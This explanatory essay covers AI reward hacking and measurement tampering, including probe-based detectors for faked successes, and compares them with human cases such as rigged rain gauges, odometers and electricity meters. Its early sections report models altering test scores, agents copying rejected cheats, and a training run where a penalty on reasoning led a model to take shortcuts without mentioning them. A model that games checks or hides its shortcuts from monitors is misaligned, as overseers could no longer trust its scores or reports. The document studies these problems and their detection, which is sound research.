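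The likely explanation is that when the instructions forbid cheating, each successful cheat also rewards the model for disobeying instructions, and it carries that disobedience over to other tasks. Inoculation prompting would then help because the instructions allow the cheating, so there is less disobedience to carry over. But the tests still pass when the code doesn't work. A developer who relied on this remedy alone would have a better-behaved model but couldn't use its score to tell whether its code worked.

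The researchers taught the model how to cheat and picked vulnerable tasks, so the study shows that this can happen with real training tasks, but not how often it happens in normal training. InternetUA mentions another Anthropic study, from August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat in training also went on to more serious misbehaviour.

### Google's accidental penalty

An obvious response to cheating is to penalise it whenever it appears. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often mention there the shortcut they are about to take. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning too.

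Over one run, words related to hacking appeared 61 percent less often in the model's reasoning, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives further details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26 percent more common.

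Suppose, as an approximation, that the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26 percent. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the figures would be as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On these assumptions, the number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about 10 percent, while the number it took silently roughly quadrupled. An overseer who judged progress by the wording alone would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was cheating more. Similarly, if Enemalta had fined its technicians for writing "altered meter" in their logbooks, they could have kept altering meters and stopped recording it.

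The run is good evidence that penalising the reasoning makes it less informative. In a comparable run where the model's thoughts were hidden, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the change in wording probably came from the penalty and not from training in general. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The comparison concerns the wording of the reasoning, so it doesn't establish that the penalty caused the extra cheating, which might have increased anyway. It also doesn't show that the model was hiding anything on purpose. Training favours whatever scores well, and reasoning without the telltale words would have scored better even if the model had no plan to conceal anything. At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning still had some value as evidence,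 though less than before.

The run also doesn't settle whether developers should penalise tampering found in the work itself. METR had warned in 2025 that this could go wrong in a similar way, because a model that loses reward only when a monitor catches it can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. But this penalty would at least target the tampering, unlike a penalty on the model's reasoning, which targets its admission of what it did.

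Prohibitions can change how models cheat, even without any training. When Kouremetis added increasingly strict warnings to the cybersecurity tasks, cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, a much bigger effect than METR had seen with o3, but four models cheated more after a warning. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the testing system, which is closer to tampering.

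If other agents see a cheat, rejecting it can also fail to prevent more cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 AI agents in groups that shared their work. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. The other agents learned from the rejected work that a shortcut existed, and many tried it. Vaid counts any cheating that gets past an automated check, so these figures too include more than altered tests.

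### Are these ordinary software faults?

Many engineers would call all of this bad test design, because each altered score depended on a mistake by the people who built the test, such as letting the model edit the grading program. On this view, programs have always done what their instructions literally reward, and the normal response is to fix the fault and run the test again. Calling the result cheating or deceit would add a motive that nobody has observed. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, similarly objects that talk of rogue agents is unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the real issues, but still takes the incidents seriously.

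This view explains the older cases well. METR's example is an AI system that played a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The system had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game were or what the designers wanted, so it could not have told a shortcut from a proper solution. The view also leads to sound practical advice, and METR itself suggests that developers who detect a hack repair the scoring function instead of punishing the model.

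A fault in the test explains why the score could be altered, but not why o3 kept altering scores after METR had told it not to, or why people who did the same tasks for money almost never did so. In Gray Swan's tests, the models faced the same scenarios with the same faults, yet their rates ranged from 0.8 to 62.8 percent. Some of that gap may come from models recognising a test, but most of it must come from how the developers trained them. Anthropic's 2025 study is even harder to explain by a faulty test alone, because the damage spread beyond a false score to work that the test had never covered.

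A developer can measure a trained model's tendency to exploit faults without assuming that the model has motives, much as an engineer can measure a metal's tendency to rust. The advice to fix the tests also becomes harder to follow as tasks get more difficult. METR found that telling a clever optimisation from a hack could already take specialist knowledge and a careful reading of the code, and a tester who can't tell them apart won't know there is a fault to fix.

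## Experiments on detecting measurement tampering

A model's internal activity may reveal whether a success is real or faked even when a tester can't tell by reading the work. A language model converts each text it processes into long lists of numbers, and researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell real successes from faked ones using those numbers. In 2023, Roger and colleagues tested such probes on their four datasets. In later tests on two of them, the best probe ranked real successes above faked ones in at least 96 percent of comparisons. Probes did much worse on the other two in the original tests. Roger and colleagues wrote or generated all the tampering themselves, whereas the models in METR's tests altered their scores unprompted.

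### Trusted and untrusted examples

Each example in the benchmark consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and the ground truth. For example, in the vault with two cameras, the text would describe what happened in the vault, and each measurement would be whether one camera shows the diamond. The detectors have no access to the ground truth for the difficult examples. Roger and colleagues used that ground truth to score the detectors and to choose which techniques to feature in the paper, which may make the results look slightly better than they are.

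The trusted set contains examples simple enough for people to understand fully, so they can rule out tampering and rely on the measurements. The untrusted set contains harder examples, some of which involve tampering, but nobody knows which ones. A developer could get two such sets by first training a model to imitate people, whose actions an overseer can follow, and then training it to score higher by whatever actions work.

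A detector only has to sort the untrusted examples in which every measurement is positive, because only those earn the reward. The diamond dataset's training data show how the groups compare in size.

| Group | Examples | Measurements | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 5,000 | All correct | Present in half |
| Untrusted, real positives | 8,000 | All positive | Present |
| Untrusted, fake positives | 2,000 | All positive | Gone |
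| Untrusted, mixed | 3,000 | Some positive, some negative | Almost always gone |
| Untrusted, negative | 7,000 | All negative | Almost always gone |

A developer who rewarded every untrusted example whose measurements were all positive would reward 10,000 examples, a fifth of which would involve tampering.

### The four datasets

The diamond dataset consists of short computer programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault. The three checks are the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness of any object in it, and whether a printed list of its contents mentions a diamond. The ground truth is whether the diamond is still in the vault.

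For the second dataset, GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, wrote stories about an AI system with a profit target. In some, the system plans to mislead the company's auditor instead of earning the money. GPT-4 then judged whether the money would really be in the account, and what the auditor would find on the bank's website, in a call to the bank and in the transaction records.

The researchers call the text properties dataset "very artificial and convoluted". Each example contains a passage and a list of rules for rewriting it, and each rule applies only if the passage meets a condition. The detector must determine whether the passage meets the last rule's condition. The measurements record whether the rewritten passage contains positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film. The last rule would add these features, but other rules can imitate them.

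In the function correctness dataset, the task is to determine whether a piece of code solves a programming problem, and the measurements are the code's test results. In one example, a function that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead, but it passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

That last example is closer to a badly specified task than to tampering, because the tests are intact but too few. The stories and text properties datasets have a different weakness. Their ground truth is GPT-4's judgment, so when GPT-4 is mistaken, a detector that gives the correct answer is scored as wrong.

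### How the probes work

The main techniques begin by training a language model to predict the measurements, including the false ones. To predict that a camera will show a diamond, the model needs some way to detect that the diamond is there or that somebody has tampered with the camera. Researchers hope that both facts appear in the model's internal activations, where a probe can find them.

The most successful technique, probing for evidence of tampering, relies on examples whose measurements disagree, as the vault's two cameras do when tampering is incomplete. The procedure has four steps.

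1. Train the language model to predict each measurement, and whether all of them will be positive, then freeze it so that it no longer changes.
2. Collect its internal numbers for the trusted examples and for the untrusted examples with mixed measurements. Leave out everything else.
3. Train a probe to tell these two groups apart.
4. Apply the probe to the untrusted examples with all-positive measurements, and treat those that resemble the mixed group as suspect.

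If h is the list of internal numbers for an example, the probe gives each number a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability p that the example is free of tampering:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make p high for trusted examples and low for mixed ones. In the diamond dataset, the probe would learn from 5,000 trusted examples and 3,000 mixed ones.

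The probe has a harder task than the comparison of sensors in Shrigonda, because it is trained on cases where measurements disagree and must then recognise tampering that left every measurement in agreement.

Another technique, the dirtiness probe, compares trusted positive examples with untrusted positive ones. Both real and fake positives in the untrusted set will differ from the simple trusted examples, but the fakes may differ more.

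Probing after concept erasure starts from the fact that real and fake positives have the same measurements, so the measurements can't separate them. The researchers average the internal numbers for untrusted examples with all-positive measurements, subtract the average for the other untrusted examples, and call the difference d. They then remove the part of each example that lies in the direction of d:

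h′ = h − (h·n)n, where n = d ÷ ‖d‖

This removes most of what a simple probe could use to predict the measurements. The next step is to train a probe on the trusted set to predict whether all the measurements are positive. Measurements and truth always match in that set, so the probe may have to rely on the truth.

The fourth technique, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the language model. The model is still trained to predict individual measurements on every example, but it is trained to predict the combined verdict only on trusted examples and on untrusted ones with a negative measurement. It is therefore never trained to link signs of tampering to an all-positive verdict. This explanation may be wrong. On the diamond dataset, the technique scored 0.89, while a simpler version that entirely left out untrusted examples whose measurements were all positive scored 0.90.

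### Scores on the benchmark

The benchmark's score, the Real vs Fake AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen real positive as more genuine than a randomly chosen fake one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Suppose a detector rates three real positives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two fake ones 0.6 and 0.1. The real positive has the higher rating in five of the six pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the score is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83.

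The researchers compared the techniques with simple baselines, such as training a model on the trusted set alone and hoping it would generalize. As an upper bound, they trained probes on the true answers, which a developer wouldn't have in practice. For each dataset, they used the smallest model that could predict the measurements reasonably well.

The two detection scores in the next table are the original ones, as quoted in Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. The third column gives two AUROC scores for predicting the measurements, one for single measurements and one for whether all are positive. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts.

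| Dataset | Model and parameters | Predicting measurements | Best detection result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | CodeGen, 350 million | 0.97 and 0.93 | 0.95, far above the baselines |
| Stories | Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.92 and 0.91 | 0.86, above the baselines but well below a near-perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | MPT, 7 billion | 0.84 and 0.75 | Above the baselines, well below the ceiling |
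| Function correctness | CodeGen, 2 billion | 0.77 and 0.80 | No technique beat the simplest baselines |

Probing for evidence of tampering gave the best result on the stories and text properties datasets, and was one of the two best techniques on the diamond dataset. The paper is inconsistent about the diamond result, saying in one place that no technique came close to the ceiling and in another that four did. A detector that scores 0.95 still puts one pair in 20 in the wrong order.

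On the stories, probes trained only on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real successes. What they had learned from the simple stories misled them on the complicated ones. Exclusion fine-tuning worked on the diamond dataset but did poorly on all the others.

A larger model did not guarantee a better score, since the 7-billion-parameter model was tested on one of the hardest datasets. Within the diamond dataset, though, weaker models made worse detectors. The researchers repeated the test with three Pythia models trained on little code. The score for predicting whether all the measurements would be positive was 0.94 with 410 million parameters, 0.89 with 160 million and 0.87 with 70 million. Even probes trained on the true answers did much worse on these models, so the models' internal numbers probably contained less information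 about the true answers.

A developer also needs a cut-off rating below which to reject an example. The researchers tried to set one without using any true answers, by fitting two bell curves to the detector's ratings and treating the lower curve as the fakes. They aimed to let 5 percent of fake positives through, and two of the probes let through 3.8 and 3.5 percent. This is encouraging, but the AUROC doesn't show how many real successes the same cut-off would reject.

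The diamond test also left out examples in which the diamond is safe but somebody has tampered with a measurement, which made up half of the generated data. The researchers excluded them because a developer could use either a diamond detector or a tampering detector to remove the incentive to tamper, and the two would classify these examples differently. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but someone using the detector would still have to decide how to handle such cases.

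### What the probe may be learning instead

The most successful probe is trained without any confirmed fake positives. One reader therefore asked whether it learns to tell fake positives from real ones, or only to tell fake positives from cases where the diamond is plainly gone. The researchers replied that their wording had been confusing. Every trusted example gets the same label, whether or not the diamond is there, and only the examples with mixed measurements get the other. They added that what the probe learns "sometimes generalizes" to telling fake positives from real ones.

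This clarifies what the probe trains on but not what it learns, because many distinctions could separate the two groups. Roger and colleagues demonstrated one such distinction with a version of the stories that stated in advance whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe failed with this version, and they concluded that it could learn to answer "would the overseer find evidence of tampering?" instead of "is there any tampering?"

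The two questions have the same answer for every example the probe trains on, but opposite answers for a fake positive, where the tampering succeeded and the auditor finds nothing. The probe is needed only for fake positives. Training an entire model to recognise evidence of tampering, without first training it to predict measurements, worked much better on this version, and some variants scored between 0.9 and 0.95.

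The researchers call this version unrealistic because a real plan wouldn't come with a note about what the auditor will find. But a capable model may well predict what its overseers will notice without being told. If so, the probe could answer the easier question in real use too.

### What has to be true for detection to work

Learning from mixed measurements requires that some tampering is incomplete and that honest work rarely produces mixed measurements. The diamond and stories datasets meet both conditions. The function correctness dataset doesn't, because code with an innocent bug often passes some tests and fails others. Mixed measurements also arise by chance in the text properties dataset. This may be why the probe did worse on these two datasets. But both also had measurements that the models found hard to predict, and the benchmark can't separate the two explanations.

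Training can also make incomplete tampering rarer, because a half-successful attempt earns no reward. The probe then has fewer examples to learn from just as complete tampering becomes more common. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, or that developers could generate some with a separately trained model in a safer environment. In both cases, the probe would learn from people's idea of tampering, which might differ from what the model in training does.

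The technique could also penalise an AI system for protecting the measurements from an outsider. If the system defends the cameras against a burglar, the probe may flag its actions because a failed defence would have left the cameras in disagreement. The technique can't reliably distinguish such a defence from successful tampering by the system.

The trusted examples must also resemble the untrusted ones closely enough that tampering is the main difference the probe can find. In the function correctness dataset, every trusted function has four lines or fewer, so a probe could separate many trusted examples from mixed ones by length alone, which wouldn't help it find fake positives. The trusted stories have a similar problem, because they use simple sentences and the untrusted ones often don't. The results were more encouraging in the diamond dataset. The researchers held back a quarter of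 the more complicated kinds of action during training, and the detectors did about as well on programs that used them.

Finally, the model must internally represent whether the outcome is real, in a form the probe can read. A model can sometimes predict measurements without representing this. For example, it could predict a test result by checking only the lines of code that the test runs, without working out whether the whole function is correct.

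The diamond results are weaker evidence on this point than they seem. When the researchers replaced the programs' keywords and common terms with arbitrary letters, the score for predicting whether all measurements would be positive fell only from 0.96 to 0.94, and the detection scores stayed similar. They took this as a hint that the models relied mostly on patterns in the generated data, and little on what they had learned about code. Those patterns might not exist in programs that people or AI systems write for a purpose.

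*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) proposes a more direct way to study what a model represents, which is to probe its internal activity on a fixed set of honest and dishonest solutions at successive points in training. Separate probes test for an assessment of whether the solution is correct, a prediction of whether it will score well, and reasoning about how to exploit the scoring. Because the solutions stay the same, researchers can see whether the model's assessment of their correctness has changed.

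### Later results on the same datasets

Daniels and colleagues returned to the diamond and stories datasets in 2025, using models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters. Probing for evidence of tampering was still the best technique, and it scored higher than in the original study.

| Dataset | 2023 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.95 | 0.985 |
| Stories | 0.86 | 0.961 |

On the stories, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 14 percent to about 4 percent. These are the strongest results on the benchmark, but they came from repeating an old technique, and Daniels and colleagues caution against comparing the two sets of scores directly. They suspect that small differences in the underlying prediction model, such as its random starting point and the order of its training data, caused the gap. If so, the technique's performance depends heavily on details that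 developers have no obvious way to get right.

Their own method, ACE, doesn't need mixed measurements. It trains two classifiers to be right on the trusted examples and to disagree more confidently on the untrusted examples where they already differ most. One classifier should learn to predict the measurements and the other the truth. Measurements and truth differ only on fake positives, so the classifier that outputs "no" when the two disagree is the one to trust.

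ACE scored within 0.01 of the best probe on the diamond dataset and beat the baselines by a wide margin on the stories. It could therefore be useful against an AI system too capable to leave failed attempts. But ACE needs an estimate of how often the measurements differ from the truth. The researchers set the minimum for this estimate at 10 percent, which was about the true rate of fake positives in the data. A developer who didn't know the true rate could easily set the minimum too high, which would make ACE label real successes as fakes.

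### Unusual internal activity

In mechanistic anomaly detection, a detector could learn what a model's internal activity looks like during normal work and flag anything unusual, without needing examples of tampering or disagreement. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this on models they had trained to answer questions correctly when the prompt included names from one group and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it included names from another. The detectors learned from easy questions with correct answers, then had to spot the faulty rule on harder questions.

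The best type of detector scored an average of 0.936 for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters but only 0.791 for a Llama model with 8 billion. Scores for the Llama model were below 0.8 on everything except arithmetic, and many were close to chance. No detector worked across all the models and tasks. These averages come from detectors that had access to the unlabelled test examples, and detectors without that access did somewhat worse.

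An earlier version of the data allowed another shortcut. Every correct answer went with the name Alice and every faulty one with Bob, so a detector could succeed by using the name. When Johnston and colleagues used many different names, detection became worse on most tasks, and much worse on some.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid reading the internal numbers directly. They make many small random changes to the model's parameters and record how each change affects its answers on a trusted set and on the new example. If the same mechanism produces both, their errors should rise and fall together. The score for a new example x is the average correlation with the trusted examples z₁, z₂ and so on:

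score(x) = average over i of corr(ℓ(zᵢ), ℓ(x))

Here ℓ measures how far the altered model's answer is from the correct answer on a trusted example, or from the model's original answer on the new example. A low score suggests that something unusual produced the answer.

The method scored at least 0.98 on several types of backdoor in language models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model and set off by a particular trigger. The score stayed high even for models altered to hide the backdoor from detectors that read internal activity. This is the best result of any detector here that needs no examples of misbehaviour, but a backdoor is probably easier to detect than tampering. A planted behaviour has to stay separate from the model's normal work to go unnoticed, and the method exploits that separation. A model that picks up tampering while learning to write code might use much the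 same mechanisms for both.

### Detectors in real training

None of these detectors was tested on a model that was learning at the same time. Roger and colleagues used fixed examples, which had not adapted to the probe, and named this as a limitation. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) only partly addresses it. The paper trained three open models on mixtures with between 5 and 90 percent reward hacking examples, and tested a monitor on mixtures it had not seen. But the monitor had learned from one model trained only on ordinary examples and another trained only on reward hacking, so it relied on clearly labelled misbehaviour, which Roger and colleagues assume will not be available.

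*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports the experiment closest to real use. A model began overwriting its tests during training without being prompted to. A detector's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked once the researchers used it to penalise the model. A score of 0.985 on fixed examples is therefore weak evidence of how well the same probe would work as part of a training signal.

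## What made these measurements easy to tamper with

Only a few cases of tampering with payout triggers are public in enough detail to compare. In all of them, someone who stood to gain could influence the measurement, either directly or by bribing a person who could. In most, the payout also happened before anyone checked the measurement against other evidence. Some of the triggers relied on a single source, and some paid out without a human decision, but neither was true in every case.

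### The cases compared

The table leaves out the Indian weather stations because too little is public about who interfered with them and what they gained. The Paris column assumes that somebody tampered with the thermometer, which is likely but unproven.

| | Colorado and Kansas | Paris | Mango Markets | Odometers | Malta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was measured | Rainfall over two months | The day's highest temperature | Price of a token | Distance driven | Electricity used |
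| Who could reach it | Anyone near the gauges | Anyone near the sensor | Anyone with enough money to trade | The car's owner | The utility's technicians |
| Who gained | Everyone insured in the affected cells, guilty or not | Traders who had bet on a higher reading | One trader | The seller | Customers, and the technicians they bribed |
| Sources | At least four stations per cell, but the same people could reach several | One station | Three exchanges, all open to the same buyer | One odometer, plus earlier readings if somebody kept them | One meter per customer |
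| Payment | Gradual | All or nothing | Gradual | Gradual for the resale price | Gradual |
| When money moved | Within months | Within days | Within half an hour | At the sale | With each bill |
| Time to detection | About six months | Days at most | Hours | At the sale in Belgium, perhaps never without earlier readings | Two to three years |
| Reversal | Through the courts, years later | None so far | Partial, by a settlement | Belgian buyers can cancel if they get no Car-Pass | Partial, by an amnesty and prosecutions |
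| How it came to light | Damaged gauges and odd insurance claims | No nearby station recorded the jumps | The money was gone | A reading lower than an earlier one | A clampdown on electricity theft |

Access is the only feature all five cases share, though it took different forms. The sensor at Charles de Gaulle stood on a public road, according to Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets*. Maltese customers had the meters in their own homes but needed a technician to alter them, and the Mango trader changed the price by buying. Most of these measurements had some protection, but often not against the kind of tampering that occurred. Enemalta, the Maltese power company, had guarded its meters mainly against customers, and the checks on American rainfall data were designed to find mistakes.

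In most of the cases, payment came before the check. Belgian odometers are the exception, because the buyer can see the car's earlier readings before paying, and Belgium also had the largest fall in fraud. The speed of payment alone explains little. Maltese customers usually received a bill every two months, compared with the half-hour at Mango, but the extra time did not help because the company took at least two years to find the altered meters.

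Detection nearly always depended on information the trigger did not use, such as repair tickets or the temperature at another station. In Malta, Enemalta found the altered meters during a wider clampdown on theft, for which it had set up a specialised unit, according to MaltaToday's *Police set to arraign account holders over electricity theft*.

A sliding scale removes the large reward for crossing a threshold, but it still rewards false readings. All the cases except Paris involved gradual payments, under which every false millimetre or kilometre is worth something. In Paris the payment was all-or-nothing, so a small change in the reading could decide the whole amount, which clearly raised the rewards for tampering.

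### Why several sources did not help

A single instrument decided the payment in Paris and Malta, and for an odometer without a register. But the rainfall index in Colorado and the token price at Mango each combined several sources, so reliance on one instrument doesn't explain every case.

Using several sources protects against accidental errors because unrelated faults rarely coincide. Suppose each of four weather stations has a 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting a dry month, and the faults are unrelated. The chance that all four are wrong in the same month is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 160,000. That calculation no longer applies if one group of people can reach all four stations, because the group could falsify all four readings in the same month. Protection against tampering therefore depends less on the number of instruments than on the number of unconnected people who would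 have to take part.

By that standard, a Belgian car's mileage is better protected than a Colorado rain gauge's readings, even though the car has only one odometer. To understate the mileage, the seller would need help from the register or from the businesses that reported the earlier mileage.

Relying on a single source does not always lead to tampering either. The station at Charles de Gaulle was already used for parametric insurance when the suspicious bets were placed, and there are no public reports of anyone tampering with it for an insurance payout. The insurance had named clients and a company that watched the readings, while the bettors were pseudonymous and the platform had no money at stake. This is only one station, but it suggests that whether a thermometer is safe enough to use depends on the contract.

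### When a person decides

Automated payouts give nobody the chance to refuse, but tampering can be widespread even when a person must approve the payment. Odometer fraud is the most widespread tampering in the table, although a used car is sold only if the buyer agrees. Buyers could judge the mileage only from the dashboard. In the American government's 2002 study, buyers of rolled-back cars overpaid by an average of $2,336, according to The Auto Channel (2002).

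Ordinary crop insurance, which pays for assessed losses, also attracts fraud. The Colorado Sun (2024) describes tobacco farmers in North Carolina who hid part of their harvest and claimed for a failed crop. A court ordered the insurance agent accused of leading them to pay $16.6 million in restitution. In another case, tomato growers and their associates invented production histories and photographed damage from a hailstorm they had staged. They took in $9 million between 1997 and 2001, about three times what the rain gauge conspirators collected.

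A person who approves payments therefore helps only if they have information that the claimant can't falsify and enough time to use it. The people who ran Mango paused the platform, but the money had already left. Automation made that case worse by giving people less time to act. It probably mattered much less in Malta, where meter readers were still visiting many of the customers with altered meters.

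### When tampering pays

Tampering pays when the expected gain is greater than its cost plus the expected penalty:

qG > C + pF

Here G is the gain if the tampering works and q is the chance that it does. C is the cost of tampering, p is the chance of getting caught, and F is everything the person then loses, including any money they have to return.

Published totals allow a rough version of this calculation for past cases. The Colorado conspirators collected about $3 million, and the two ranchers later agreed to pay $6.6 million in restitution and civil settlements. If the tampering cost almost nothing, the expected financial penalties outweighed the gain only if the chance of getting caught was above 3 ÷ 6.6, or about 45 percent. This ignores prison, which has no obvious dollar value, and treats the conspirators as if they pooled their money. The ranchers presumably thought their chances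 of getting caught were much lower. They may have been right about any tampering in earlier years, since prosecutors could not go back beyond the statute of limitations.

Malta's penalties had been much weaker. MaltaToday's *No criminal steps against consumers who report irregularity voluntarily* reports that, under a procedure dating from 2006, customers who settled with Enemalta paid for the electricity they had taken, plus interest and a 10 percent penalty. Before interest, a customer who had stolen €100 worth of electricity paid €110. In September 2014, after the scandal, The Malta Independent (2014) reported that the fine had risen from 10 to 200 percent of the amount stolen, so the same customer would pay €300.

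| Penalty on top of repayment | Total due for €100 of stolen electricity | Chance of getting caught at which the payment equals the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | €110 | 91 percent |
| 200 percent | €300 | 33 percent |

No utility catches 91 percent of theft, so the old penalty alone could hardly deter anyone. Tamperers also had to bribe the technician and risk prosecution, and both lower the percentages in the table. Even so, if the penalty does little more than return the money, getting caught is much like repaying a loan with interest.

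The penalty in the Mango Markets case is still unsettled. The trader obtained about $110 million. He returned about $67 million under a settlement, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*, leaving him with more than $40 million before the cost of the trades. His identity was never in doubt, so his main risk was legal.

A payout trigger's designers can make tampering less attractive by increasing the penalty or by making a false reading less likely to produce a payment. In an archived account, the odometer fraud office of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration states that "prosecutions with stiff sentences" appear to be the best deterrent, though its role in enforcing the law may incline it to favour penalties. It also reports that the fraud grew between 2002 and 2005, as higher car prices and demand for low-mileage used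 cars made it more profitable.

In Belgium, by contrast, Car-Pass reduced q, the chance that a rollback would raise the price, and the fraud fell by almost 98 percent. The two countries differ in many other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is hard to find evidence that penalties alone have achieved a fall that large. Blocking the gain also deters people who don't expect to be caught, and nobody has to identify them.

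### Instruments built for another purpose

A false reading is worth the total that all contracts tied to it would pay out. Each company that writes a contract knows only its own share of that total, and the people who run the instrument may know none of it. New contracts can therefore raise the gain from tampering for years while the cost of tampering stays the same.

A passing traveller had nothing to gain from a false temperature reading at Charles de Gaulle until somebody offered bets on it. The stakes rose more slowly for the rain gauges in Colorado. The government began selling the rainfall insurance widely in 2007, but the weather service didn't consider fencing a gauge until after the ranchers had tampered with it.

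The money tied to ordinary weather stations is growing quickly. Kalshi, an American rival of Polymarket, says that trading in its weather and climate contracts has risen 500 percent in a year and is heading towards $1.1 billion a year, according to Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026). That figure overstates the reward for any one false reading, because the trading is spread over many places and dates, and trading volume is much larger than the winnings. Some of the growth comes from farmers who buy contracts that pay out in heat waves. These contracts do the same job as parametric insurance, but may use stations that nobody has secured for that purpose.

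Kalshi has responded by having the data checked before it pays. Under an agreement announced in August 2026, The Weather Company, which runs weather.com, compares each observation with nearby stations and weather models, and screens out physically implausible values. It can use more than 400,000 personal weather stations as well as government ones. These checks would probably have flagged the two jumps in Paris. They are much less useful against a false reading that looks like normal weather, and owners of personal stations could falsify their own readings.

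People also tamper with instruments that are still used for their original purpose, such as electricity meters. Utilities have always used these meters for billing and expected some customers to cheat. Malta's protections matched the stakes reasonably well but were designed to stop the wrong people.

### What the record leaves out

All five cases are known because somebody noticed, so they probably give a distorted picture of how people tamper with measurements. Cut wires and a five-degree jump on a spring evening are easy to recognise once someone looks, but a gauge that read slightly low for a few years might never attract attention. Undetected cases may involve subtler changes, smaller gains or more patient people, so the features in the table may partly reflect which kinds of tampering get caught.

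The amounts of money are biased too. The fourteen Maltese customers whom prosecutors charged together were accused of stealing an average of about €6,600 each. But Enemalta expected to recover €10 million, according to The Malta Independent. Even if that sum included penalties and came from all of the estimated 1,000 customers, it would average €10,000 each, or €25,000 if it came only from the 400 or so who applied for the amnesty. The customers who ended up in court were probably among the smaller ones, since most of the amnesty applicants were businesses, and one had five altered meters.

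Failed attempts are even harder to find, because they produce no suspicious payment. One of the Colorado conspirators went back after a storm to collect the cover he had put on a gauge and found it missing. The Colorado Sun reports that he told investigators he "presumed his tampering had been noticed". That detail is public only because he later pleaded guilty. The failed attempt to get the journalist in Israel to change his report is known because he went to the police.

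The record also lacks a comparison group. Nearly every rain gauge in farming country is within reach of somebody with insurance, and presumably nobody has tampered with most of them. Access may therefore be necessary for tampering, but it can't be enough to cause it. A proper test would compare triggers that people tampered with to similar ones they left alone, but nobody has collected that information.

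The official who ran the weather office in Pueblo saw only one case of tampering with weather data in 31 years, which suggests that it is rare. Crews visit the gauges regularly, so they would probably have noticed frequent vandalism, but they could easily have missed subtle interference that nobody was looking for. The $3 million that the conspirators collected is also a small sum, less than 0.02 percent of the $19.3 billion that federal crop insurance paid out in 2022.

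The heading "Common problem with crop insurance" in FOX Weather's *Colorado ranchers get prison time, millions in fines* is a fair description of crop insurance fraud, but prosecutions usually concern false production records or hidden harvests. The U4 review of corruption in climate insurance names no case of a tampered index. It mostly covers officials who misuse the money after a payout, and it identifies the size and speed of parametric payments as a particular weak point. But the review derived likely risks from known types of corruption rather than searching for cases, so the lack of a named case is only weak evidence that index tampering is rare.

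Tampering looks much more common where someone has checked for it without waiting for a prosecution. The rate was about 3.5 percent in the American odometer study and 10 percent in the Puerto Rican spot check of electricity meters, though the spot check may not have been random. An odometer or a household meter affects one person's money, and that person can reach it every day. Someone tampering with a rain gauge has to do it repeatedly and in the open, and much of the benefit goes to neighbours who may know nothing about it. These differences could explain why odometer and meter fraud is routine, while rain gauge fraud made national news.

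### Jamaica's hurricane bond

A catastrophe bond is insurance funded by investors, who lose some or all of their money if a disaster meets the bond's conditions and otherwise get it back with interest. In 2024, the World Bank issued one covering Jamaica for $150 million against hurricanes, and Jamaica received the full amount after Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025. The payout depended on the storm's central pressure and path, as reported by the US National Hurricane Center. A separate company, AIR Worldwide, calculated whether these met the conditions, and the World Bank announced the result on 7 November (World Bank, 2025).

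There are no reports that anyone tried to tamper with this trigger, although it looks like a more likely target than those in the table. It relied on one agency's data, and the payment was about 50 times what the Colorado conspirators collected.

The most important protection is that nobody in Jamaica could change the measurement. Nobody can lower the pressure at the centre of a hurricane the way they could cover a rain gauge, and forecasters estimate that pressure by combining data from aircraft, satellites and ground stations. The agency that reports it belongs to another government, gains nothing from the payout, and publishes the same figures for everyone in the storm's path. A false value could be checked against all the other observations of one of the most closely watched storms of the year.

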